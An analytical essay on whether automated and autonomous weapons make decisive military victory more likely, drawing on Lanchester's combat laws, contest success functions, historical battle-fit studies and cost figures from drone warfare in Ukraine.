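# Does automated military force make decisive victory more likely?

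## What is a decisive victory, and what counts as automated force?

Automated force means armed forces in which machines do work that soldiers used to do, whether a person steers the machine by radio or the machine steers itself. Machines are taking on a growing share of this work. Crewless aircraft watch and bomb, small drones chase vehicles along roads, and tracked robots carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back. Strategists disagree about how automated force affects power contests, in which organised groups use or threaten force to settle who controls territory, a government or a policy. They disagree partly because people use the word "decisive" to mean several different things.

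### Winning more often, winning cheaply and winning for good

The claim that machines make victory more decisive usually combines three claims: that the stronger side wins more often, that it wins faster and with fewer losses, and that its gains last. One of these can easily be true without the others. In late 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban out of Kabul within six weeks of the first air strikes, and very few Americans died. But the Taliban retook the city in August 2021.

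Israel's wars against neighbouring states show a similar gap. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) attributes it to Israel's limited aims. Conquering those neighbours would have left Israel governing large Arab populations, so it won its wars, stopped short of conquest, and fought the same enemies again. A side can also become more likely to win but take longer to do it. For example, an army that can replace every lost machine but cannot break through a defended line may be almost certain to outlast its enemy, yet still need years to do so.

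Distinguishing the claims matters because most evidence is relevant to only one of them. A guidance chip that lets two drones do the work of nine lowers the cost of destroying a tank, but it doesn't directly affect whether the people of a captured province will accept a new government.

### Military decision, conquest and coercion

A military decision is an outcome in which one side can no longer resist by organised fighting. A decisive victory is a military decision that also settles the political dispute in a way that lasts. Nobody has fixed how many years the settlement must last, and some cases will always be a matter of judgement.

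Few wars end in a military decision. According to Gartzke, this is because combatants learn as they fight, and once both can see where the war is heading, they have good reason to strike a deal before the loser is helpless. A war that ends in a bargain does not meet the definition of a decisive victory, even if the winner got everything it wanted, so counting only decisive victories would understate how often force works.

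Force can be used for conquest, which means taking land, property or people, or for coercion, which means making someone comply. Gartzke illustrates the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands a wallet is using coercion, even if he hurts the victim, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. A mugger who knocks the victim out and takes the wallet is using conquest, because the victim's decision no longer matters.

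India took Goa from Portugal by conquest in December 1961. Indian troops overran the territory in about two days, and the Portuguese garrison surrendered. Portugal refused to recognise the loss until 1974, but India did not need its consent. Portugal could still fight elsewhere, so the fighting settled only who held Goa. That result has lasted more than sixty years, which makes it a fair example of a decisive victory.

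NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 was coercion. The alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without a ground invasion, until President Slobodan Milošević agreed to pull his forces out of the province, as NATO had demanded. There was no military decision, because his army could have gone on fighting, and 25 years later Serbia had still not recognised Kosovo's independence.

Whether a government needs conquest or coercion depends on what it wants. It can take territory and property without the owner's agreement, but it can't impose a policy that way, because someone has to keep carrying the policy out. Gartzke sees a long shift among modern governments from conquest towards coercion, partly because rich economies find it cheaper to buy what they need than to occupy the places that produce it. If he is right, fewer governments may need machines that are very good at seizing ground. Coercion depends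 heavily on the target's resolve, meaning how much it will endure before it gives in, and destroying its equipment is only one way to weaken that resolve.

### Who is fighting whom

In a war between states, both sides have armies, industries and territory to lose. Military victory is easy to picture in such a war, because the losing army surrenders, breaks up or runs out of the means to fight. Whether the political result lasts depends on what the winner demands and whether the loser can rebuild.

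An occupier fighting insurgents has a harder time recognising a military decision, because insurgents who bury their rifles and go home can start fighting again. Insurgents also tend to care more about the outcome, since, as Gartzke notes, they are fighting for their homeland while the occupier is often projecting power far from its own. As the weaker side, they have good reason to avoid the large battles that would suit the stronger one. They win by coercion, rarely by conquest, making the occupation more of a burden than it is worth until the occupier leaves.

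A ruler facing a population may have won militarily from the first day, because most populations have no organised armed force. But the population may still not obey. The ruler wants people to work, pay taxes and follow orders, so killing them defeats the purpose. Rulers usually rely on legitimacy, the population's acceptance of their right to rule, to get obedience without constant force. Where legitimacy fails, they depend on soldiers and police, who come from the same population and may refuse to shoot. Automated force could reduce that dependence, so it could matter even if it were no better at fighting than the people it replaced.

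A war can change from one kind of contest to another. The Iraq war began in 2003 with an American-led invasion and was a war between states for about three weeks, then an occupation facing insurgents for years. Evidence about machines from the opening weeks of such a war is a poor guide to the years that follow.

### From remote control to autonomy

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find versions of this definition at the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar signals, all of which have existed for decades.

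Narrower definitions also have problems. British military doctrine of 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the Ministry of Defence declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on wording that is close to the American text but covers only systems capable of attacking in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider this too broad as well, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. Legal rules are even less developed. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on such weapons but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

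Who wins depends less on what a system is called than on which human jobs it has taken over. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between software that guides a weapon over the "last mile", systems that act alone throughout an engagement, and swarms. Adding simpler arrangements below these three gives a rough scale of automation.

Remote control is the lowest level of automation. A pilot usually flies a basic FPV drone into its target using the picture from its camera. If the enemy jams the radio link, the attack fails. Many ground robots, the unmanned land vehicles that armies use for supply, evacuation and combat, are also controlled remotely. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Machines replaced infantry in the Ukrainian assaults it describes, but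 operators steered the robots by hand in at least one of them.

At the next level of automation, the machine navigates by itself, but a person still looks for the target. According to Focus.ua's *Тотальна війна дронів*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics builds a reconnaissance drone that flies to an area and returns almost at the press of a button, and its newest version can work without satellite navigation. Part of the appeal for the army is saving labour, and soldiers have asked the company for ways to let one person handle several machines.

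The next kind of automated force is terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and software flies the drone for the final stretch. One Ukrainian module does this for the last 500 metres. In November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone lost contact with its operator but still struck what was probably a Russian tank, as the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe recounts in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Terminal guidance may make drones much more accurate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, put the hit rate of FPV drones at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so one or two drones often do what had taken eight or nine. One module costs $50 to $100, and soldiers learn to use autonomous systems in a day or less. The Decoder notes that CSIS drew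 on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and arms manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial interest, so the figures are better read as evidence that guidance improves accuracy than as a controlled measurement of how much.

At a higher level of automation, a person picks only an area and the software picks the aim point. Russia used such a drone on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators sent it towards a particular petrol station, and an onboard system, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose what to hit. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, exploded there and killed three people. A CSIS researcher called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026),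 which relays a New York Times investigation.

A fully autonomous weapon searches for, chooses and attacks targets without an operator after launch. A swarm goes further, with many such machines exchanging information and adjusting to one another.

### How much autonomy weapons had at the end of 2026

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine still needed a person to choose the target. A minority guided themselves over the last stretch, and a few Russian designs could both choose a target and fly to it on their own, though badly. CSIS reported in March 2025 that swarms that coordinate themselves were at an early experimental stage, and McAuliffe still called them the next step in Salon in September 2026.

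Nobody has reliable totals for drones with autonomous functions. McAuliffe judged from reports of their use that they made up a small percentage of the millions of drones the two armies had deployed. The last firm number is from 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and produced about two million drones of all kinds, a ratio of about half of one per cent. That share has very probably risen since. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision in use in August 2026 and wanted such functions on every front-line drone.

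The best physical evidence of full autonomy comes from wreckage. Ukrainian analysts took apart Russia's V2U drone, in service since early 2025, and found a small Nvidia computer able to run decision-making software. The V2Us they recovered late that year no longer carried the communications equipment an operator would need. In other Russian drones, investigators found unencrypted files listing the kinds of objects the software was meant to recognise and attack. Together, the missing equipment and the target lists are fairly strong evidence that the designers intended full autonomy, though they do not prove how the drones behaved in flight.

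By December, reports were more explicit. Citing an investigation by the Ukrainian organisations AIN and Molfar, Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. The computers they use cost around $100. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports similar comments from Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who said that some Russian strike drones are fully autonomous and others combine remote and automatic control. In March 2025, when the V2U was only just coming into service, CSIS had reported that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. That finding now looks out of date for Russian weapons.

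These drones, however, choose targets poorly. Lee says their recognition software produces so many false positives that nobody should use it without a human in charge. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Kyiv's own defences explain the strikes on the city. One layer of jamming blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control, so the drones that still get through are the ones guiding themselves, more or less "at random", as he put it in a Facebook post quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. According to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, he also says that under jamming the standard program keeps such a drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program has it strike anywhere.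 Beskrestnov has a stake in the reputation of Ukrainian jamming, but Lee, who has none, agrees that the drones choose targets poorly.

Ukraine has been more cautious, at least on paper. Its defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, whereas Russian officials define human control more loosely, as the power to alter a system, limit its targets or switch it off. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that his forces had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link, but that Ukraine had not put it into mass production. Such claims need some care. Ukraine reportedly used "fully autonomous" quadcopters near Bakhmut two years earlier, but other reports suggest that soldiers had programmed them in advance, which would make them closer to guided missiles than to weapons that choose their own targets.

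### Surer or rarer

Some people expect machines to make decisive victory more likely. Soldiers take two decades to grow up and months to train, they tire and desert, and their deaths turn the public at home against a war. Factories can replace lost machines. A side with enough machines could keep attacking until its opponent has no means left to fight, then hold what it took without steady losses of garrison troops wearing down its will. Gartzke accepts part of this argument, as he expects automated systems to dramatically weaken the ability of forces without the technology to win in direct combat.

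Others expect machines to make decisive victory rarer. In this view, opponents who would lose in direct combat will avoid it, and rivals who can afford a $100 computer will copy the machines. Governments may also start more wars and finish fewer of them if few people die in the fighting, because, as Gartzke argues, such fighting reveals little about how much either side is willing to bear.

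## How do models turn resources into a chance of winning?

Whether automated force makes decisive victory more or less likely depends partly on how an advantage in force affects the outcome. Strategists and economists have two simple kinds of model for this relationship. Lanchester's laws describe how two forces destroy each other in battle, and the contest success function gives each side's probability of winning based on the effort each puts in.

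### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives them in a few lines. Call the number of units on each side A and B. Each unit on side A destroys a enemy units per day, and each unit on side B destroys b. Everyone can see the enemy, and a unit that has destroyed one target turns to the next. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

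dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and integrating what remains gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, the difference between them stays positive, so side B runs out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its number of units. This is the square law, and it describes aimed fire.

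Now suppose that neither side can see its targets, and both fire into an area where they know the enemy to be, as artillery often does. A shell is more likely to hit something if the area holds more units, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing and integrating again gives the linear law:

aA − bB = constant

Here a and b also depend on how far the enemy has spread out, since a shell that lands among scattered units hits fewer of them. Lanchester derived the same law for ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which soldiers fight one-on-one while the rest wait behind them.

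If 1,000 units fight 500 of the same quality until the smaller side has almost nothing left, the larger side keeps 1,000 − 500 = 500 units under the linear law and √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, under the square law. To fight to a draw, the smaller side needs units twice as effective under the linear law and four times as effective under the square law.

Aimed fire and area fire differ in whether extra units protect the units already there. Doubling a force doubles the number of shots it can fire in both cases. Under aimed fire, it also spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many targets, so each unit lasts longer. Under area fire, the extra units also give the enemy more to hit, which cancels this protection.

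Splitting a force greatly weakens it under aimed fire. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many units, but the other side's units are three times as effective. If 1,000 units fight 500, the larger side wins with 500 left. But if the smaller side can fight the larger one in two halves, one after the other, it wins with 289 left.

The square law may not hold when a few very capable machines face a large army. MacKay points out that in such a lopsided fight the smaller side can find targets everywhere, while the larger side cannot bring all its weapons to bear on so few opponents. The fighting is then closer to the linear law, at least in its early stages. To draw against ten times its number, a side needs units 100 times as effective under the square law, but only ten times as effective under the linear law.

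The two laws can also apply to opposite sides of the same war. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman modelled guerrillas who could see the soldiers they were shooting at, while the soldiers fired into areas where guerrillas might be hiding. As the guerrillas became fewer, the soldiers hit them less often. If surveillance drones let the soldiers aim, the guerrillas could lose much of that protection. Better aim may not settle an insurgency, though, and *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) also includes collateral damage.

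### From strength to odds

Lanchester's equations leave no room for luck. The side with the greater fighting strength wins every time, even if its lead is tiny. Economists who study conflict use a formula that does leave room, the contest success function:

p = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

Here p is the probability that side 1 wins, F1 and F2 are the two sides' military efforts, and m is the decisiveness parameter. Gordon Tullock used the formula in 1980 to describe competition for political favours. Jack Hirshleifer applied it to armed conflict, and in 1996 Stergios Skaperdas showed which assumptions lead to it. The main assumption is that only the ratio of the efforts matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change p.

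If m is zero, effort makes no difference and every contest is a coin toss. The higher m is, the more an advantage is worth:

| m | Chance of winning with a 2:1 advantage | Advantage needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 81:1 |
| 1 | 67% | 9:1 |
| 2 | 80% | 3:1 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.7:1 |

When m = 0.5, even a side with an enormous lead in resources faces real doubt about whether it will win, but when m = 4, a side that can outspend its rival by 75% can be fairly confident of winning.

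The formula is loosely related to Lanchester's laws. If F counts units and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total fighting strength, m = 1 corresponds to the linear law and m = 2 to the square law. Under the square law, a 3:1 advantage in units gives a 90% chance of winning. An old military rule of thumb uses the same 3:1 ratio, but it is usually about attacking a prepared defender, while the formula treats both sides alike. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) takes a more direct approach, adding random effects to Lanchester's equations to explain the rule.

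Wars can be hard to predict even when m is high, because both sides choose their effort. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which the side that makes more effort always wins, and lists military conflicts among the applications. In equilibrium, each side picks its effort at random from a range, because a predictable rival would be easy to outbid. The outcome is therefore uncertain when governments choose their effort, even though that effort then decides the winner. Evenly matched sides gain nothing on average, because the cost of competing cancels out the value of the prize.

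### What automation could change

Automation could change four quantities in these models: numbers, effectiveness per unit, the rate at which a side replaces its losses, and m. Changes that affect both sides equally tend to cancel out. If both sides double their numbers, F1/F2 stays the same and so do the odds. If both double their effectiveness under the square law, the same side wins with the same number of survivors, in half the time. A technology that both sides adopt can therefore shorten battles without making victory more likely.

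When only one side becomes more effective, the value of the gain depends on which law applies. CSIS gave ranges for the hit rates of FPV drones with and without terminal guidance, and the midpoints of those ranges imply that guidance makes each drone about five times as effective. That is worth as much as having five times as many drones under the linear law, but only about 2.2 times as many under the square law, where fighting strength is proportional to effectiveness and to the square of numbers.

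Automation may do more to increase numbers, since a country can field more machines than it can recruit soldiers. Machines still need people to launch, repair and supply them, but MacKay's treatment of support troops suggests that using people this way doesn't simply weaken a force. If each fighting unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit, a force is strongest with half its units in support.

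Replacing losses matters more the longer a war lasts. Suppose again that 1,000 machines face 500 under the square law, and that each machine destroys one enemy machine every 100 days. The larger side loses five a day and the smaller side loses ten. If their factories deliver exactly five and ten a day, both forces stay the same size, but this balance is unstable. If the smaller side's factories deliver eleven a day instead, its force starts to grow, the larger force starts to shrink, and the smaller side eventually wins. Under the linear law, a side that keeps a lead in replacement rate times effectiveness eventually overcomes any disadvantage in starting numbers. A production lead can thus make victory almost certain, even if it takes a long time.

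Lanchester's equations fit FPV drones poorly, because a drone that crashes into its target is more like ammunition than a unit that survives to fire again. Wayne Hughes's salvo model, published in 1995 for warships armed with missiles, fits better. If ten ships launch four missiles each at ten enemy ships, and each enemy ship can stop three, 30 of the 40 missiles fail and ten get through. If two hits sink a ship, five ships sink. With eight more missiles, 18 get through and nine ships sink. Firing 20% more missiles nearly doubles the damage, because the defences were already stopping as many as they could.

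The same arithmetic should apply to one-way drones attacking a defended target. Near the point where defences reach capacity, a small advantage has a very large effect, which is what a high m means. But a small improvement in defence can remove that advantage. If each of the ten ships in the example could stop one more missile, the original 40 missiles would sink no ships.

A higher m makes the stronger side more likely to win, but an even contest stays at 50% at any value of m. It is hard to tell whether automation raises m. A large battle consists of thousands of small exchanges, and if their results are independent, luck mostly cancels out and the stronger side wins more reliably. Cheap machines multiply the exchanges, and better sensors turn area fire into aimed fire, so both should raise m. But identical machines can fail together, for example when one new jamming method disables a whole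 fleet, and then luck no longer cancels out. Forces that disperse and hide also push the fighting back towards the linear law.

None of the four quantities determines whether the loser accepts the result, so the models mainly address who wins militarily and what losses each side takes. Some simulations add the will to fight, and some forecasts model growing robot economies instead of assuming a fixed replacement rate. Recent extensions of Lanchester's equations have mostly addressed other problems. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), for example, deals with forces fighting in several places at once. A good model of drone warfare would probably have to count drones, launchers and operators separately, because each side can lose and replace them at very different rates.

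### How the laws fit real battles

The best result for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, which American forces took from Japan in February and March 1945. The Americans landed 73,000 troops in all against 21,500 defenders. J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle in 1954 and judged by eye that it fitted well. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel’s Verification of Lanchester’s Square Law*, repeated the fit by computer. The data cover 36 days.

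Stymfal measured each fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The square law scored 0.994. In the best fit, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American. The Americans had about 3.4 times the numbers, which the square law turns into an advantage of more than eleven to one, so they won anyway.

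This is weaker evidence than it looks. Daily figures for Japanese losses are not available, so Stymfal could compare only the American numbers with real data and had to take the Japanese ones from the model. The number of troops still in action is also a running total that changes smoothly, so a high score is easier to reach than it would be for daily losses. Many other versions of the equations scored above 0.99. Stymfal's day-by-day calculations of the defenders' effectiveness also varied a lot and drifted downwards, although Lanchester assumed it was constant.

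The Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943 are a harder test, because researchers have daily figures for both sides. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and men into a weighted measure of strength, and found that the linear law fitted best over ten days of the campaign. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well.

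Some of these studies also tested a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. The scores are far below those for Iwo Jima:

| Battle and study | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, Stymfal | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Ardennes, Lucas and Turkes, weighted forces | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, Lucas and Turkes | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
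| Kursk, Lucas and Dinges, troops in combat only | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |

Lucas and Dinges raised the Kursk scores to around 0.8 by splitting the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. But Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) point out in *Putting the art before the force* that using the average losses in each phase also scored 0.8. The improvement therefore came from knowing what kind of fighting took place in each phase, and Lanchester's equations added almost nothing. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, also searched for the best weights for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, but they barely improved the fit.

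Pincombe and colleagues found stronger evidence against the square law in the Kursk data. On days when Soviet forces were larger relative to German forces, Soviet losses were also higher relative to German losses, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law implies the opposite. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

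Their most useful finding is that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, closely tracked Soviet losses, with a correlation of 0.89. This is the linear law with German shots in place of German soldiers. Over most of the battle, the amount of ammunition used each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were there. If these results hold more widely, the number of drones an army owns matters less than how many it can launch in a day at targets it has found.

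More flexible equations fit past battles more closely. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports errors below 0.5% for German strength at Kursk, where the square law was off by 7% early in the battle. But extra flexibility makes it easier to match a battle whose course is already known, so a close fit is weak evidence that the equations can forecast the next one.

MacKay responds to the poor fits by arguing that people are unlikely to collect accurate daily figures under the conditions Lanchester assumed, which are constant slaughter with no tactics. Where good figures exist, they probably describe a series of small engagements rather than one big one. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, cites a similar point by the analyst Daniel Willard, that large battles consist of many smaller fights. On this view, the equations help people think about how the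 conditions of a fight affect its result, and military teachers still value them for that.

The reply is reasonable, but MacKay concedes that the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that the general form is of little use for predicting any particular one. One analysis of a range of battles gave exponents under which a side with half its opponent's numbers would need only about 1.6 times the effectiveness to draw, less than under either of Lanchester's laws. Anyone who uses the square law to forecast a robot war is choosing the version that gives numbers the most weight, and neither Kursk nor the Ardennes supports that choice.

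### National resources and the use of force

Tests on many battles and wars raise similar doubts about counting resources. The political scientist Stephen Biddle concluded in his 2004 book *Military Power* that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting results. He thinks how an army uses its forces matters more than its numbers or technology. Modern weapons kill troops who move in the open, so the armies that do well have mastered what he calls the modern system. Their soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, suppress the enemy with fire and move in small independent units, while their commanders keep reserves and defend in depth. In Lanchester's terms, an army that does this well forces its opponent to fire at areas while still aiming at individual targets itself.

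Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, accepts that skill matters but disputes Biddle's test. Biddle compared casualty ratios, which measure how well each soldier fights, with national totals, which measure how much a country has. Large countries often make up for poor troops with more of them, so there is little reason to expect the two measures to correlate. Beckley recalls a Finnish saying that one Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but what happens when the eleventh arrives? Under the square law, soldiers ten times as effective can hold off only about 3.2 times their number. Biddle's results on territory were also mixed, because attackers gained less ground where defenders were packed more densely.

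Beckley's own test used income per head and a dataset of 381 battles fought since 1900, 223 of which had enough data for his main regression. Richer countries consistently lost fewer soldiers relative to their opponents, even after he controlled for troops, tanks, aircraft and artillery. Education and most measures of culture stopped mattering once he included income, and democracy appeared to make armies fight slightly worse. The pattern held when he replaced income with energy use or steel production per head, and again in a separate dataset of wars between pairs of countries.

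Beckley's explanation is that rich economies produce better equipment and more skilled people to operate and maintain it. In 1850 India's economy was twice the size of Britain's, but Britain's income per head was four times as high, and Britain dominated India. In a later article, *The Power of Nations*, Beckley also argues against measuring power by total population and GDP. He would instead measure a country's assets minus its liabilities.

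These results support a link between wealth and fighting well, but Beckley's full model accounts for only 46% of the variation in casualty ratios. The battles he studied also end in the 1980s, long before armies had cheap drones, and a good casualty ratio does not guarantee a win. Forecasters before the 1991 Gulf War had far more information about both armies than most forecasters have, yet the best available estimate of American casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

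Wars are also a biased sample of contests. According to Beckley, the side with fewer resources has won about half of modern wars, but he thinks this is weak evidence about whether resources matter. A government that expects to lose usually concedes before fighting starts, so wars tend to break out when one side has more resources and the other has more resolve. The same problem will affect any attempt to judge automated force by counting victories. If one country's machines clearly outmatch its neighbour's, the neighbour may concede without a fight, and a list of wars will not include that success.

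## Does cheap automated force favour the richer side?

The battles Beckley studied were fought when the most effective weapons were expensive, so rich countries could afford more of them. Cheap drones might reduce that advantage, because an army that can't afford an air force can still buy thousands of small aircraft. But the richer side can buy even more of them.

### The cost of a hit

The price of a drone matters less than the cost per hit, which is the price divided by the share of drones that hit. The hit rates and module price cited earlier from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* show how much terminal guidance lowers that cost for FPV drones.

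If a basic FPV drone costs $500 and has a 15% hit rate, the middle of the CSIS range without guidance, an army uses 6.7 drones and spends about $3,300 per hit on average. With a $75 guidance module and a 75% hit rate, it uses 1.3 drones and spends about $770, less than a quarter as much. Across the CSIS ranges, the cost per hit falls by a factor of three to seven. The assumed price of the drone barely affects this result. If the hit rate rises fivefold, a $100 module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $25.

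The pilot's skill matters much more. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time. For a pilot who hits 40% of the time, guidance only cuts the cost per hit from $1,250 to about $770. Guidance is therefore worth most to an army short of good pilots.

These figures rest partly on manufacturers' claims. The module's price comes from its maker, The Fourth Law. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that in early results from one brigade, the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. A guided drone may also hit a tank but miss its weakest point. Even if guided hits did only half as much damage, the same damage would cost about $1,530, less than half the original $3,300.

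### When both sides improve

Suppose one side spends $10 million a month on FPV drones and the other spends $5 million. Without guidance, they score about 3,000 and 1,500 hits. If both add the module, they score about 13,000 and 6,500. The fighting becomes far more destructive, but the richer side still scores twice as many hits, so its chance of winning under the contest success function stays the same.

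An improvement gives one side an advantage only while its rival lacks it. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, although encryption makes the software harder to copy. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how Russia is also developing its own software and supply chain. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* compares this competition to the Red Queen effect, in which both sides must keep improving to maintain their relative positions.

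Cheap weapons can reduce the richer side's advantage even when both sides have the same ones, because the richer side usually owns more of the expensive equipment. When hitting a target costs less, an army with many expensive tanks has more to lose than an army of scattered infantry with drones. The richer side can adapt by buying different equipment, but this takes time.

### The cost of stopping a drone

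The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. The best-known example in Ukraine is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) reports that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000, while one Patriot missile costs more than $3 million. Firing a Patriot at a Shahed can therefore cost Ukraine more than 85 times what the drone cost Russia.

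Interceptor drones, which chase other drones and destroy them in the air, cost only $3,000 to $5,000 each. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put their success rate at over 60%, but Online.UA's *Ukraine can defeat Russia in the sky*, which relays a Forbes report, says crews need to launch two or three at each target. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, counted about 6,300 interceptor sorties and just over 1,500 Russian drones destroyed in February 2026, which suggests an even lower success rate of about one drone destroyed for every four sorties.

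| Way of stopping a $35,000 Shahed | Cost per Shahed destroyed | Ukrainian spending per $1 of Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile | over $3 million | about $86 |
| One NASAMS missile | just over $1 million | about $29 |
| Interceptors with a 60% success rate | $5,000–8,300 | $0.14–0.24 |
| Three interceptors per target | $9,000–15,000 | $0.26–0.43 |
| Interceptors at February's rate | $12,600–21,000 | $0.36–0.60 |

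The last row counts every sortie as using up an interceptor, which overstates the cost if some return. It also counts all the drones destroyed as Shaheds, although some were other types.

Even so, interceptors cost Ukraine less than the Shaheds cost Russia in every case, though decoys narrow the gap. Foam and plywood drones make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks, and if Ukrainian crews couldn't tell them from Shaheds, the interceptor cost per real Shahed would rise by half. At February's rate, it would be $18,900 to $31,500, only a little below the price of a Shahed. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, says in *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) that interceptors are "dozens of times cheaper" than Shaheds, but the prices in Military Times imply seven to twelve times.

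The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Firing a $3 million missile at a $35,000 drone can make sense if it saves a power station, although that missile is then unavailable against a more dangerous target. The ratio also has to be compared with the two sides' budgets, because a defender with ten times the attacker's money can afford to spend up to ten times as much on each exchange. A much richer country can therefore tolerate a bad ratio, but a country whose budget is close to its enemy's cannot tolerate one of 85 to 1.

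### Production and replacement

In a long war, a side also needs to replace weapons as fast as it uses them. Russia increased its Shahed launches from about 2,000 a month in December 2024 to more than 5,000 a month in December 2025. At two or three interceptors per Shahed, Ukraine needed 10,000 to 15,000 interceptors a month, and by January 2026 it was making 45,000 a month. Russia would have had to launch at least 15,000 Shaheds a month to use up that supply.

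However, producing enough interceptors did not guarantee enough successful interceptions. February's 6,300 sorties were only about one-seventh of January's production. An interceptor can reach a Shahed only within about 20 kilometres, so an army needs crews in the right places and sensors to locate targets. The official figures are also hard to reconcile. Fedorov credited interceptors with more than 33,000 kills in March, over twenty times Syrskyi's figure for February. They were probably counting different things, perhaps because Fedorov included small drones over the front line. If so, the comparison between sorties and production is only a rough guide.

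Ukraine has also expanded other kinds of production. It was making about 300 long-range attack drones a day in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). In the first half of that year, the defence ministry signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (between $7 billion and $8 billion), according to *Defence Ministry contracts over UAH 333 billion worth of drones* (2026). This was more than double the amount for the same period of 2025, and FPV drones took the largest share. UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026) reports that by October, contracts for FPV drones were 54% above the total for all of 2025 and deliveries had grown nearly 3.7-fold.

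The military pays far more than $500 for some of its small drones. In one week of April 2026, its procurement agency bought 14,125 reconnaissance quadcopters for roughly $3,000 to $5,000 each (143,000 to 219,000 hryvnias), according to *Defense Procurement Agency orders drones worth 2.5 billion* (2026).

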